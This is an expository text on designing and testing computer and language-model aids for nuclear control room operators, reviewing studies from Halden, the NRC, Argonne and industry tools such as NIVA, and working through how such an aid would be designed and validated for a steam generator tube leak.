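| Computerised procedures | The written procedure and, in many versions, live readings | The current step, and sometimes whether its condition holds | Whether the step suits the situation |
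| Diagnostic support | Live readings and a model of the plant | A likely fault, sometimes with a response | Whether the diagnosis is right and the response is wise |
| Language-model assistants | A typed question, with documents or live readings | A written answer | Whether the answer is true and applies to this plant |

### Fewer alarms

Alarm processing applies rules to signals before the operators see them, to prevent a flood of alarms like the one at Three Mile Island. One rule might drop the low-flow alarm for a pump that is shut down for maintenance, since that alarm is only a nuisance. Another might drop "level low" once "level very low" has sounded, because the first alarm is then redundant.

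The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes an experiment that John O'Hara of Brookhaven National Laboratory and his colleagues ran at Halden. They varied three features of the alarm system. Alarms appeared on fixed tiles, on tiles combined with a message list, or inside the diagrams of the plant. The computer removed no alarms, only nuisance alarms (about half the total), or both nuisance and redundant alarms (about three-quarters). The less important alarms were either hidden until an operator asked for them or moved to a separate low-priority list.

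The researchers combined these features into eight designs. Six crews used every design twice, once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator from the plant that the simulator modelled. Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively. The designs made little difference to the plant, the operators' tasks, their situation awareness or their workload, and the few effects mostly depended on how complex the scenario was.

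O'Hara and his colleagues concluded that all eight designs were good, that the control room offered plenty of other information, and that operators changed where they looked to suit the design. The field studies in Canada make the last point believable, because operators there also adapted their monitoring to the equipment they had. But each design had only twelve runs. If a design led crews to mishandle one disturbance in five, twelve successes in a row would still happen about 7 per cent of the time, and more often if some crews were better than others. The researchers also included no deliberately poor designs, so the experiment can't show how much harm a bad alarm system does.

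The operators' opinions differed more than their performance. They liked the largest alarm reduction best, and when they reviewed the alarms the rules had removed, they found nothing important missing in any of the sixteen scenarios. They preferred hiding these alarms to moving them to a low-priority list, which might distract them or be read by mistake. They also valued fixed tiles because an important alarm was always in the same place, but new alarms became hard to pick out when many arrived together.

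However, they did not want the computer to delete anything. In Roth and her colleagues' study, one crew traced a leak through an old entry in the printed alarm log. If a designer had classed that alarm as noise and deleted it, the crew would not have had that clue.

Companies often judge alarm processing by the percentage of alarms it removes. O'Hara and his colleagues reviewed earlier research and found no study showing that removing alarms improves operators' performance. Their own experiment supports the practice mainly because experienced operators wanted it and it did no visible harm.

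### Procedures on a screen

A 2011 guide from the engineering association IEEE classifies computerised procedures by how much the computer does. The simplest systems display the text and help the operator navigate it. Others show live readings next to each step and can check the step's condition, such as whether a pressure is above a limit. The most automated can also send commands to equipment, usually after the operator authorises a step or a sequence of steps.

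In 1995 Sharolyn Converse reported a test of COPMA-II, a computerised procedure system from Halden, in *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II*. Eight teams of two licensed operators ran a small-scale model of a pressurised water reactor. Each team handled one accident with paper procedures and another with the computer. During accidents, operators made half as many errors with the computer as with paper but took longer to start a procedure. In normal operation, the two methods did not differ in speed or errors. Operators' workload ratings did not differ consistently between the two methods.

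This is better evidence than exists for most control room tools, because licensed operators did the same kind of work with and without the aid. A slower start matters little if the procedure lasts an hour, but it could matter if the first action is urgent. Fewer errors in following a procedure don't show whether the crew would notice if it was following the wrong one.

Roth and O'Hara interviewed operators and watched them use a new alarm system, new plant displays and computerised procedures in a full-scope simulator. In 1999 they reported that the new systems also changed each crew member's responsibilities, how the crew communicated and what its members knew about the plant. When supervisors no longer ask for each reading, operators have more time to look around, but they can lose track of where the supervisor is in the procedure unless the supervisor tells them.

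A computer that evaluates procedure steps can also apply them too literally. In the emergencies that Roth and her colleagues studied, five crews that were deliberately cooling the plant sensibly ignored the literal wording of the step about steam generator pressure. A computer that checked the pressure readings against that wording would have sent them back to the start of the procedure. A programmer could add an exception for deliberate cooling, but only after someone recognized the need for it.

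In the Halden experiment with eight crews, the procedure system never failed. A more useful test would have the computer evaluate a step wrongly, for example because a sensor had failed, and record how long each crew took to notice.

Some plants nevertheless use computerised procedures. The French company EDF built them into its N4 reactors, which started up in the 1990s, and South Korea's newer plants also have them.

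### Programs that diagnose faults

Idaho National Laboratory built a prototype that tracks the crew's place in a procedure and tries to determine what is wrong with the plant. Ronald Boring, Kenneth Thomas and colleagues described it in *Computerized Operator Support Systems to Aid Decision Making in Nuclear Power Plants* (2015). The prototype covers the system that cleans the primary loop's water. It combines a digital alarm system, computerised procedures, piping diagrams and a module that recommends how to respond to a fault. The operator decides whether to follow the recommendation.

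This is a recommending aid, but the crew can check its recommendation against the diagram and the procedure on the same screens. An experiment is needed to find out whether crews do so when they are busy. The 2015 paper describes the first round of development and does not report one.

Argonne National Laboratory has developed a diagnostic program called PRO-AID, which reasons from physical laws such as the conservation of mass and energy. A simple pipe shows how such reasoning works and where it stops. Suppose the pipe has three flow meters in a row, which read *F*₁, *F*₂ and *F*₃. In steady flow all three should agree, so the program calculates two differences:

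$$r_1 = F_1 - F_2, \qquad r_2 = F_2 - F_3$$

If the middle meter reads too high, *r*₁ becomes negative and *r*₂ positive. If water leaks out between the first two meters, *r*₁ becomes positive and *r*₂ stays at zero. The program can distinguish these faults without earlier examples of either. But if the first meter reads too high, the pattern is the same as for the leak, so the program should list both explanations until other evidence, such as a wet floor or a temperature reading, separates them.

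In 2024 Akshay Dave, Tat Nghia Nguyen and Richard Vilim of Argonne connected a physics-based diagnostic tool to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. Their paper, *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, demonstrates the combination on a molten salt facility. The diagnostic tool identifies the fault, then the language model explains how the fault relates to the sensor readings and answers the operator's questions.

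This division of labour is sensible because engineers can check the physical reasoning separately from the wording. But the explanation adds no new measurements. If the diagnosis is a leak when the meter is actually at fault, a fluent explanation could make the mistake more convincing. To measure the benefit for operators, researchers would have to compare how often people reject wrong diagnoses and accept right ones with and without the explanation. The 2024 demonstration did not make this comparison.

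Human Progress' *Nuclear Power Is Back and Now AI Can Help Manage the Reactors* relays a later newspaper account of PRO-AID, which says the program monitors the plant in real time and language models alert staff and explain when something seems wrong. The tool had not yet reached a commercial plant, according to April 2025 reporting relayed by Slashdot. Vilim hoped it would help companies avoid replacing some retiring employees, and he expected them to put the staff who monitor several plants in one place. For those uses, the tool would have to do more than explain a fault to a crew that already has enough people to check it.

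### An assistant for a model reactor

Lim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors*, gave a language model live readings and forecasts. Their rig at Texas A&M University has three loops of piping and a motorised mock control rod. Four electric heaters totalling 15.7 kilowatts take the place of nuclear fuel.

The rig has a digital twin, a computer simulation that runs alongside the equipment and is based on a physics program for reactors. A small neural network, trained on about an hour of data (3,706 time steps), speeds up the prediction. It uses the last 30 seconds of readings to forecast the next ten seconds. In the test data, its temperature forecasts were typically wrong by 1.4 degrees. It could simulate nearly six minutes of operation in about half a second by running the forecast forward repeatedly.

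When someone types a question, the software collects the temperatures, pressures, flows, heater readings and rod position, and labels each with its place in the rig. It adds the twin's forecast and the operating limits, which are 80 °C for the water loops and 200 °C for the heaters. The software sends all of this to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows the answer on a dashboard. GPT-4o had no access to a calculator, database or other tool.

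In the printed example, the rig is idle at about 26 °C. The user asks GPT-4o to analyse the rig's present state and forecast what will happen if it has to supply 1.89 kilowatts of electricity, a figure the rig only calculates from its heat. GPT-4o's reply is that the control rod should move from fully inserted to about 66 per cent, which would raise the heating power to 5.33 kilowatts, and that the operator should watch the temperature limits and move the rod gradually.

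The numbers in GPT-4o's output match the input, but its analysis is confused. It compares the idle rig with the forecast for higher power and treats the difference as a shortfall. It attributes the low temperatures to "insufficient heat generation" and suggests that heat transfer from the primary loop is inadequate. Heat transfer was fine, and the temperatures were low because the heaters were off. An operator who didn't know the rig well might take the remark seriously and start looking for a fault.

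The forecast was also wrong. Lim and colleagues report that the rig needed 5.00 kilowatts of heating to meet the demand, so the twin's forecast of 5.33 was 6.6 per cent too high. More seriously, the twin predicted an electrical output of only 1.10 kilowatts, 42 per cent below the 1.89 that the user had asked for. GPT-4o had little chance of catching this error because the message it received included the heating forecast but not the electrical one.

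Lim and colleagues praise the assistant for recommending 5 per cent steps with 30-second holds and a pause when the rod reaches 80 per cent, but none of this appears in the answer they print. Perhaps it came from another run, in which case the level of detail varied widely between answers to the same kind of question. They also report that the model flagged impossible readings, such as negative flows, but not how many they tried. They conclude that the assistant reduces operators' cognitive load and can improve their decisions, but the case study measured neither because it didn't test the assistant with operators.

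### Software that watches the operator

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the plant and also estimates how likely the operator is to make a mistake. The researchers developed it for digital control rooms, where operators have to find their way through many screens, and tried it on a simulator of the HTR-PM600, a Chinese gas-cooled reactor design.

It first uses a neural network to classify the event under way, based on a stream of 33 plant measurements. In the case study, the network identified a generator losing its connection to an electrical supply bus. The next component maps the relevant procedure onto the screens, for example by turning an instruction to check a steam generator's outlet temperature into a specific series of clicks. A language model then writes code for ACT-R, a long-established computer model of human thought, which simulates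 a person finding the information, remembering it and moving the mouse.

From this simulation the system estimates how long the operator will need. It assumes that times for the task vary around a typical value, with a long tail of slow performances. If the operator has a fixed time *T*ₐ, and the typical (median) time needed is *T*ₘ, the chance of running out of time is

$$P_t = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(T_a/T_m)}{0.28}\right)$$

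where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a certain point, and 0.28 is a value recommended in NRC guidance for how much times vary. Suppose the simulation gives a typical time of 10 minutes and the operator has 15. The chance of running out of time is then about 7 per cent. If the typical time is really 12 minutes, the chance is 21 per cent. An error of two minutes in the simulated operator therefore triples the estimated risk.

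A second language-model program uses factors such as the complexity of the scenario to estimate the chance that the operator will misunderstand the situation or choose the wrong action even with enough time. A final component, the "safety gate", combines the two estimates. The gate may let the software help with small tasks such as finding a screen when the risk is low, but when the risk is high, the software can only suggest an action, explain the risk and wait for the operator's approval.

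This formally leaves authority with the operator, but the gate requires a considered decision exactly when the system has classified the operator as overloaded or likely to err. The system also mainly calculates the risk of operator error, which is different from the risk that the software has diagnosed the wrong event. A classifier trained on known events will normally match an unfamiliar event to the most similar one in its training set, and the procedure, the simulated operator and the suggestion would all follow from that match.

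The program that estimates misunderstanding is also slow, taking up to 150 seconds. The crew at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency injection within a few minutes of its start, so an estimate of the risk might have arrived just as they were cutting it back. Xiao and colleagues list faster response as a goal for future work.

In their experiment, graduate students in nuclear engineering followed shutdown procedures on the simulator and could earn a bonus for finishing quickly. The researchers mention three students when describing the set-up, but six later. Six seems more likely, because each student spent 20 to 40 minutes and the data total about three hours, whereas three students could have produced two hours at most. The researchers recorded screens and mouse movements, and report that the simulated times closely matched the real ones and that the students' own workload ratings supported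 the predictions.

These results show how well the software predicts what people do. The case study describes no session in which a student received the system's advice, so it can't show whether the advice helps. None of the students was a licensed operator. Yet the abstract presents the experiment as a demonstration that the system restrains unsafe recommendations and guides operators.

The prediction is useful even without a language model assisting operators in the control room. The system flagged one task that takes eleven consecutive screen interactions, and a designer could shorten that sequence for every operator before the plant opens. The students also used a paper card, circling each action before taking it and crossing it off afterwards. The researchers credit the card with eliminating skipped steps.

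### What an accuracy score measures

Testing a language model on a list of questions costs far less than testing a crew in a simulator, so accuracy scores are much easier to find than results from crews. The accuracy scores vary widely in what they measure.

Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, fine-tuned a small language model on documents about boiling water reactors. GPT-4o had turned the documents into 1,304 questions and answers, and Lee kept a fifth of them for testing. Lee scored the model's answers with BLEU, a machine translation measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is based on how many words, and runs of up to four words, an answer shares with the reference answer. Fine-tuning raised the model's average score from 0.027 to 0.150.

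Lee acknowledges that BLEU doesn't capture factual accuracy and uses it as a rough guide to clarity and fluency. Even that is generous for plant instructions. Suppose the reference answer is "Close valve A before starting the pump". The answer "Open valve A before starting the pump" shares six of seven words, five of six pairs, four of five triples and three of four runs of four. Its score is

$$\left(\frac{6}{7}\times\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{4}{5}\times\frac{3}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.81$$

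The second answer, "Shut valve A, then start the pump", is correct but scores zero in the standard calculation because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. An operator who relied on the first answer could be in serious trouble.

Lee mainly wanted to trace the model's new knowledge to particular parts of the network, because nuclear quality rules require a company to be able to trace how safety software works. He found the six artificial neurons whose activity had changed most and switched them off together. The score fell from 0.150 to 0.139, a statistically significant drop but only about 9 per cent of the gain from training. Most of the new knowledge must therefore be elsewhere in the network or survive without those six neurons, which leaves an inspector far from being able to trace an answer.

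A score based on correct answers is more informative. *AI in Action* (Czeszumska, 2026) reports initial tests of a tool from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, that answers questions about dismantling old plants. The experts who chose the questions could tell right answers from wrong ones, and 80 per cent of the answers were correct or partly correct. The figure doesn't show how many were fully correct. If errors are independent, someone who asks five questions has only about a one-in-three chance of getting at least partly correct answers to all of them. The consequences depend on whether that person checks the sources, which a list of questions can't measure.

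The American Nuclear Society's *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission* includes a September 2025 report that the industry lacked standard benchmarks for comparing AI products, and that a developer, Atomic Canyon, was working on some with Idaho National Laboratory. Benchmarks would help a company choose between two search tools, but they would not replace a test like Converse's, in which operators did the work with and without the aid.

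### What plants use now

The most widely adopted AI in American plants mostly handles documents. In November 2024, Atomic Canyon announced that it had installed a search tool at Diablo Canyon in California. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, it was reportedly the first generative AI system on site at an American nuclear plant. The tool was meant to cut the time needed to find a document from hours to seconds, according to Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*.

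On 18 August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American fleet. The company developed it with EPRI, the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade association) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island to share experience and raise standards. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reports that the three organisations chose Atomic Canyon through a competition.

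NIVA launched with a Knowledge Assistant, which answers questions using NRC guides, industry standards and EPRI reports, and an Operating Experience Assistant, which searches accounts of past events at other plants. In both, a model converts each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the user's question in the same way and finds the passages with the most similar lists. A language model then writes an answer from those passages and cites them. Atomic Canyon trained its retrieval models on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents.

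None of the announced functions involves the plant's controls. The user decides what to ask, whether the cited passage supports the answer, and whether it applies to the equipment in question. Whether it applies can be hard to judge, because two reactors at one site may have nearly identical procedures for a pump, and the closest passage could come from the wrong reactor's procedure. A careful user can discover this from the citation, but only by opening the document.

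The Operating Experience Assistant addresses a real weakness, since the warning from Davis-Besse never reached the crew at Three Mile Island. An engineer who searches for stuck relief valves today would probably find such an event quickly. But the operators at Three Mile Island did not suspect the valve, so they would have had no reason to search for it. Someone still has to turn old events into training and procedures for operators who don't know what to search for.

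The public evidence about NIVA's performance is thin. In *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project*, a presentation on the six-month pilot to an NRC symposium in March, EPRI's Robert Austin (2026) warned that every screenshot showed unverified output. The launch statement gives the views of organisations that built the tool. In it, Atomic Canyon reports that users have started to see benefits but gives no error rate or measurement of time saved, and EPRI's chief nuclear officer, Steve Swilley, says the tool shows how the industry can turn decades of experience into "actionable insights".

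By autumn, *IEEE Spectrum* was reporting that nearly all of the 94 operating American reactors could bring AI into their work in 2026 and that most had started to use it. A Russian article relaying this report has the headline *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* ("Operating US nuclear reactors have been connected to AI"). The headline is misleading, because the article describes office uses of AI, which are searching archives, preparing reports for regulators and finding out how others solved similar problems. In the same article, Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, says that people will have to remain involved in running plants for the foreseeable future, because the decisions are high-risk and heavily regulated.

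Some tools use plant data instead of text. Blue Wave AI Labs worked with the operating companies Constellation and Southern Nuclear to develop a program that forecasts how close the fuel in a boiling water reactor will come to its thermal limits, which protect it from overheating. The American Nuclear Society reports that the program won an innovation award from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a forecast is easier to check than a written diagnosis because the plant soon produces a value to compare it with.

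Texas A&M Engineering's *Accelerating Nuclear Engineering Research with AI* (2026) describes RADIANT-LLM, an assistant for researchers and engineers that gives the source and page number for its answers. Its developer, Zavier Ndum, says it is meant to assist them, not replace them.

The industry's next step is NIVA's third function, troubleshooting, which is closer to the work of a control room crew. It would help staff plan what to do about degraded equipment. In March Austin scheduled it for the second quarter of 2026, but at the August launch it was still in development, with a pilot planned for later in the year.

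EPRI has a related tool, TroubleBot, in a test version for its members. According to Czeszumska, a user describes a problem, can upload drawings and manuals, and gets back a table of evidence for and against possible causes, with the document and page for each item. For a vibrating pump, the table might cite a manual that links the vibration to a worn bearing and a maintenance record showing that someone replaced the bearing last month. The user still has to decide what is wrong with the pump. The table is much closer to an informing aid than GPT-4o's answer about the heated rig. Researchers could test it with licensed operators as Converse tested procedures, by giving the same crews some faults with the table and some without.

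## How would an AI aid for operators be designed and tested?

EPRI's table of evidence is meant for staff planning what to do about degraded equipment. A control room crew would have to use such a table within minutes, while doing their other work. The example below is an invented aid designed only to recognise a small leak in a steam generator tube. The readings and physics are simplified, but a real design team would go through the same steps.

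### Finding the difficulty

The team starts with event reports, interviews and recordings of crews in a simulator. Suppose these show that crews usually recognise a tube leak quickly, because a radiation monitor on the condenser's exhaust responds to it, but have trouble when the leak is small and the monitor is out of service. The remaining signs are then slight changes in pressure and level, which could have other causes. The NRC uses a similar case, a ruptured tube with failed radiation monitors, as an example of a task that procedures may not fully define.

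The recordings also need to show which part of the work goes wrong. A crew that doesn't notice the change needs a better alarm. If the crew notices it but blames a flow meter, it needs help comparing explanations, and if it suspects the tube but forgets to ask for a water sample, a reminder would be enough. In this plant, crews notice the change within ten minutes but then decide too early that a meter is faulty.

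The team should also consider solutions that need no AI. A second radiation monitor might help more than any software, and operators already know how to read one. Suppose the team considers this and still wants an aid for when both monitors are unavailable.

### The plant and the decisions

As in the earlier leak example, a clean-up system removes 5 kilograms of water per second from the primary loop and returns it. This time the cracked tube, in steam generator B, leaks only 0.2 kilograms per second, which is far too little to show on the steam side's flow meters. On the primary side, however, the automation returns 5.2 kilograms per second to make up the loss. With the same 1 per cent meter errors as before, the typical error in the difference between the two primary flows is 0.07 kilograms per second, so the leak is nearly three times the error, which is suspicious but not conclusive.

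The evidence gets stronger with time. The tank that supplies the returning water loses 12 kilograms a minute, or 180 kilograms in 15 minutes, and a faulty flow meter would not cause that loss. A chemist can also sample the water in each steam generator, which takes about an hour in this case and would show which one is leaking.

An analysis of the crew's decisions shows that if water really is escaping at 0.2 kilograms per second, the crew has to stop the leak or shut the plant down, wherever the water is going. That rate is about thirty times the 150 gallons a day that standard American operating limits allow through one steam generator, and it is also above the usual limit for a leak from an unknown place. The diagnosis mainly affects how the crew responds, for example which steam generator to isolate, which valves to close and which rooms to keep people out of. An aid should therefore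 help with these choices as well as with the decision whether to shut down.

Designers can use the abstraction hierarchy to organise such an analysis. *Using Systems Theoretic Process Analysis and Causal Analysis* (Dainoff, Murray and colleagues, 2022) draws on cognitive work analysis, among other methods, for modernising American plants.

### "Tube leak, 92%"

The team trains a model on simulated faults to estimate how well each explanation fits the live readings. It then builds two displays that use the same model and data, so that a test compares only the displays.

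The recommending version shows "Tube leak, steam generator B, 92%". The operator can read this in a second, which helps on a busy shift, but then has to decide whether to believe it. If the model is right, the crew may save twenty minutes.

The number is harder to interpret than it looks. Suppose half the training examples were tube leaks. A result of 92 per cent then means that the readings are 11.5 times as likely with a tube leak as without one (92 divided by 8). But if only 1 in 20 such mismatches in the actual plant comes from a tube leak, the odds are

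$$\frac{1}{19} \times 11.5 \approx 0.61$$

or a probability of about 38 per cent. The readings and the model are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about how common tube leaks are has changed. A company could correct for this if it knew the real frequency, but tube leaks are rare enough that the estimate would be rough.

The operator also can't see how the software treated the missing radiation monitor. If the software used the last good reading, which was normal, it counted an absent measurement as evidence against a leak. If it ignored the monitor, the 92 per cent comes from flows and levels alone. An operator who knew this would want the water sample much more.

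### The evidence laid out

The informing version shows how each reading bears on four explanations:

| Evidence | Tube leak | Leak inside containment | Leak from the clean-up system | Faulty flow meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return flow exceeds removal by 0.2 kg/s | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Supply tank has fallen steadily for 15 minutes | Fits | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Humidity and drains inside containment are steady | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
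| Drains in the neighbouring building are steady | Fits | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Condenser radiation: no data, monitor out since 09:10 | Would rise | Would stay normal | Would stay normal | Would stay normal |

Below the table, the display lists the next useful check, a sample from each steam generator, and shows that it takes an hour. It also shows that another 720 kilograms of radioactive water would enter the leaking steam generator in that hour, and more if the crack grew. A trend of the leak rate shows whether the crack is growing.

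The operator has to read all this, judge whether the sensors are trustworthy and decide whether to wait, but can also add knowledge the model lacks. For example, an operator might see that the case against a clean-up leak depends on one drain sensor in the neighbouring building, remember that the sensor stuck last month, and send a colleague to look at the floor.

A table of twenty cells is a lot to read when alarms are sounding. Displays of automation at Halden seemed to distract crews, and the table could too. The team could first show only the rows that distinguish the two best explanations and leave the rest one click away. Operators would have less to read, but this would hide evidence that might make a careful operator doubt both explanations.

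The table could also mislead a crew that diagnoses by elimination, because its designers forgot to include a column for a leak in the clean-up system's heat exchanger. Three columns contain "Does not fit", so the tube leak appears to be the cause. But in the heat exchanger, primary water gives up heat to an ordinary cooling-water circuit. A leak there, upstream of the flow meter, would produce the same first four rows while leaving the steam generators intact. A column headed "Something else" would at least remind the crew that the list may be incomplete, and a radiation reading from the cooling-water circuit would test for a heat-exchanger leak.

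### When should the aid just give the answer?

A check is useful if the errors it prevents would do more harm than the delay. Let *q* be the chance that the aid is wrong, *c* the share of its errors that a check would catch, and *H* the harm of acting on a wrong diagnosis, measured in minutes of leaking. A check that takes *t* minutes is worthwhile if

$$q\,c\,H > t$$

If the 92 per cent is accurate, *q* is 0.08. Suppose that watching the tank would reveal half the errors, and that isolating the wrong equipment does as much harm as ten hours of leaking. The left side is then 0.08 × 0.5 × 600 minutes, or 24 minutes, so watching the tank for 15 minutes is worthwhile. Even if the chemist's sample would reveal every error, the left side would be only 48 minutes, which doesn't justify waiting an hour for the result. The crew should start preparing to shut down while the chemist works.

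If the tube breaks completely, the leak might be 30 kilograms per second, 150 times as large. If harm grows in proportion to the water lost, the crew has time for a check of only about ten seconds. A direct recommendation such as "Isolate steam generator B" is then better than a table, provided that researchers have tested the aid thoroughly on ruptures and the crew can reverse the action if it is wrong. The display should still keep the evidence available for anyone who has time to check it.

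The calculation is crude, because nobody knows *H* to within a factor of two and isolating the wrong steam generator could do more harm during a rupture than during a small leak. But it suggests that one aid might need both displays and a rule for switching between them. The rule should be simple enough for operators to predict, such as switching when the return pumps can no longer keep up.

### What the NRC reviews

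An American company planning to install this aid might have to explain its design process to the NRC. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually called NUREG-0711, divides the NRC staff's review into twelve elements. The company has to manage its human factors programme, review operating experience, analyse and allocate functions, analyse tasks, set staffing and qualifications, and identify the human actions most important to safety. Its interface, procedures and training should follow from this work. It then verifies and validates the design, confirms that the installed equipment matches it, and monitors performance afterwards.

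The reviewers only judge the company's work. For the tube-leak aid, they could ask which events showed a need for it, why the company left diagnosis to the operator, and what happens to the tube-leak procedure when the display disagrees with it.

For verification, the company first compares the interface with the task analysis to see whether it gives operators what they need. If the display rounded flows to the nearest kilogram per second, a leak of 0.2 kilograms per second would not show up, and the company would have to record a "human engineering discrepancy". It would also have to record any display that operators don't need for a task, because clutter can distract them. The company then checks the design against detailed guidelines for features such as labels, colours and layout.

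A design can pass both checks and still fail in use. The table might contain the right numbers in readable type, yet lead the supervisor to stop asking the turbine operator for information. Integrated system validation, the final test, is meant to catch such problems by having operating crews use the complete design in simulated events. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out the method and criteria for reviewing it.

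The NRC wants such a test for any modification that changes operators' tasks, makes those tasks more demanding, or interacts with displays and procedures in ways that could worsen performance. A small change with little likely effect on workload or error may not need one. That exemption seems hard to justify for an aid meant to change how crews diagnose a fault, even if it only displays existing readings.

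People who have never been on the design team should run the validation. The participants should be licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, and the company shouldn't pick crews known to be good. It has to train the participants until their performance stops improving, without rehearsing the test scenarios. It should decide beforehand which measures determine whether the design passes and which only help explain the results. If the design fails a pass/fail measure, the company has to resolve the problem before the design can be accepted.

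The NRC also warns against relying on textbook accidents that fit the procedures well. It wants scenarios to include failed sensors, lost displays, sudden changes in workload, and situations designed to provoke errors so that researchers can see whether crews recover.

### A test for the tube-leak aid

A test of the aid needs at least four scenarios, because a crew that blindly followed it would do perfectly whenever it was right:

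| Aid's condition | Fault in the simulator | What the aid shows | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Tube leak, radiation monitor out | Tube leak | Confirm it and act without losing much time |
| Wrong | Leak from the clean-up system, with a drain sensor stuck | Tube leak | Find the bad sensor and reject the diagnosis |
| Silent | Tube leak, but the aid's data link has frozen | No warning | Notice that the aid has stopped and diagnose without it |
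| Outside its training | Leak in the clean-up heat exchanger | Tube leak, as the nearest known fault | Think of an explanation the aid doesn't list |

Crews should also handle comparable faults without the aid. Otherwise, researchers could find that the informing version works better than the recommending version but miss that both are worse than the existing control room.

The main measure is whether the crew reaches the right diagnosis and isolates the right equipment. Researchers can time this from the start of the fault. When the aid is wrong, they also need to measure the time from its first wrong output until the crew rejects that output. They should record what the crew did to the plant in between, because recovery comes too late if the crew has already isolated a healthy steam generator.

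Researchers need to score how often crews accept the aid's right answers separately from how often they reject its wrong ones, because a crew that distrusts every computer will score well whenever the aid is wrong. To measure situation awareness, researchers can pause the simulator and ask operators where the water is going, which reading would change their minds, and whether the aid is still receiving data. Workload ratings would show whether the table is too much to read, especially if the ratings rise when a second fault occurs.

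The order of the sessions matters more than usual. If the aid will be wrong once in fifty uses, crews who are tested with it being wrong half the time will learn to be suspicious of it. They should instead use it successfully many times in training and then meet an error without warning. Each crew can give only one result for an unexpected first failure, because after that they know the aid can fail.

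### The control room at Olkiluoto 3

Olkiluoto 3, a large pressurised water reactor in Finland with a fully digital control room, had to go through such a validation before it could load fuel. The plant's supplier hired two outside consultancies to run it in 2019. *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System* (Leitner and Miller, 2022) describes how the consultancies did it.

Six licensed crews each completed two sessions, planned to last three to six hours, in a full-scope simulator. The four scenarios were one of normal operation, one of abnormal operation and two emergencies, and three crews went through each. Besides the main event, crews had to deal with extra problems such as smoke in the control room, failures of digital controls, phone calls from management and the loss of their electronic operating manual.

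The consultants evaluated task performance, errors, situation awareness, communication, coordination and workload. They defined each scenario's expected course beforehand, with four to eight points at which observers checked whether the crew was following it. A human factors expert and a simulator trainer watched each operator. If an operator deliberately departed from the manual, the observers counted this under task performance, not as an error. This distinction would also be useful in testing the tube-leak aid, because an operator might reject its answer for a good reason or overlook it.

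Every twenty minutes, a loudspeaker prompted the operators to rate their workload on a tablet. Three times in each scenario, the consultants froze the simulation, sent the crew to another room and asked them about the plant and each other's tasks. In one test, operators chose the three most relevant plant readings from a list of six. Two simulator trainers and an engineer had worked out the right answers independently.

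Situation awareness was the hardest to measure. When asked for their next task, some operators gave a broad answer, such as raising power to 5 per cent, while others named a single valve. Both could be correct, but the consultants couldn't tell whether the operators shared the same understanding. Pausing the scenario slightly earlier or later could also change the right answer. In one scenario, a phone call was meant to persuade the crew to evacuate the control room. Some crews wanted to leave almost immediately and others not at all, partly because they weren't sure how seriously to take a simulated danger.

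Leitner and Miller considered a crew to have situation awareness once one member understood the situation and could act on it. That is reasonable for a crew that talks freely. In a test of a diagnostic aid, however, this criterion could hide the problem the test is meant to find, since the turbine operator might suspect a bad sensor while the supervisor follows the aid. The tube-leak test should record who knew what and whether they told anyone.

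The results helped the Finnish regulator, STUK, judge whether the plant was ready to operate. Leitner and Miller published the method and the difficulties, but not how many of the twelve sessions met each criterion.

### What can ten crews show?

Suppose ten crews each face one unexpected error by the aid, and all ten recover. If the true chance of failure is *p*, and the crews are independent, the probability of ten successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

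$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

Ten trials without a failure are still compatible with crews failing about one time in four. With one failure in ten, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 39 per cent.

For a bound of 1 per cent, the team needs n trials without a failure, where 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. That takes 299 trials, the same number as when testing the aid by itself, but each trial now needs a crew and a simulator. A plant with six crews would need about fifty times as many crews to use a different one for each trial.

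At Olkiluoto 3, twelve successes in twelve sessions would have given an upper bound of 22 per cent on the failure rate if the sessions had been independent. For any one scenario, with three sessions, the bound would be 63 per cent. Counting successes in so few sessions can't establish a low failure rate, though this doesn't suggest that the control room was unsafe.

Running the same crews repeatedly helps less than it seems to. Imagine that ten crews each complete thirty trials without failure. If results from the same crew have a correlation of just 0.1, the 300 trials carry about as much information as

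$$\frac{300}{1 + 29 \times 0.1} \approx 77$$

independent ones, and the bound is about 4 per cent instead of 1. The correlation is a guess, and the crews would long since have stopped being surprised.

Comparing the two displays is more realistic than proving that either is safe, but it still takes more than a handful of crews. If five of six crews recovered with the informing version and only one of six with the recommending version, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 8 per cent of the time. If the results were eight of ten and two of ten, the chance would be about 2 per cent. A test with twenty crews from several similar plants could detect a large difference but would probably miss a modest one.

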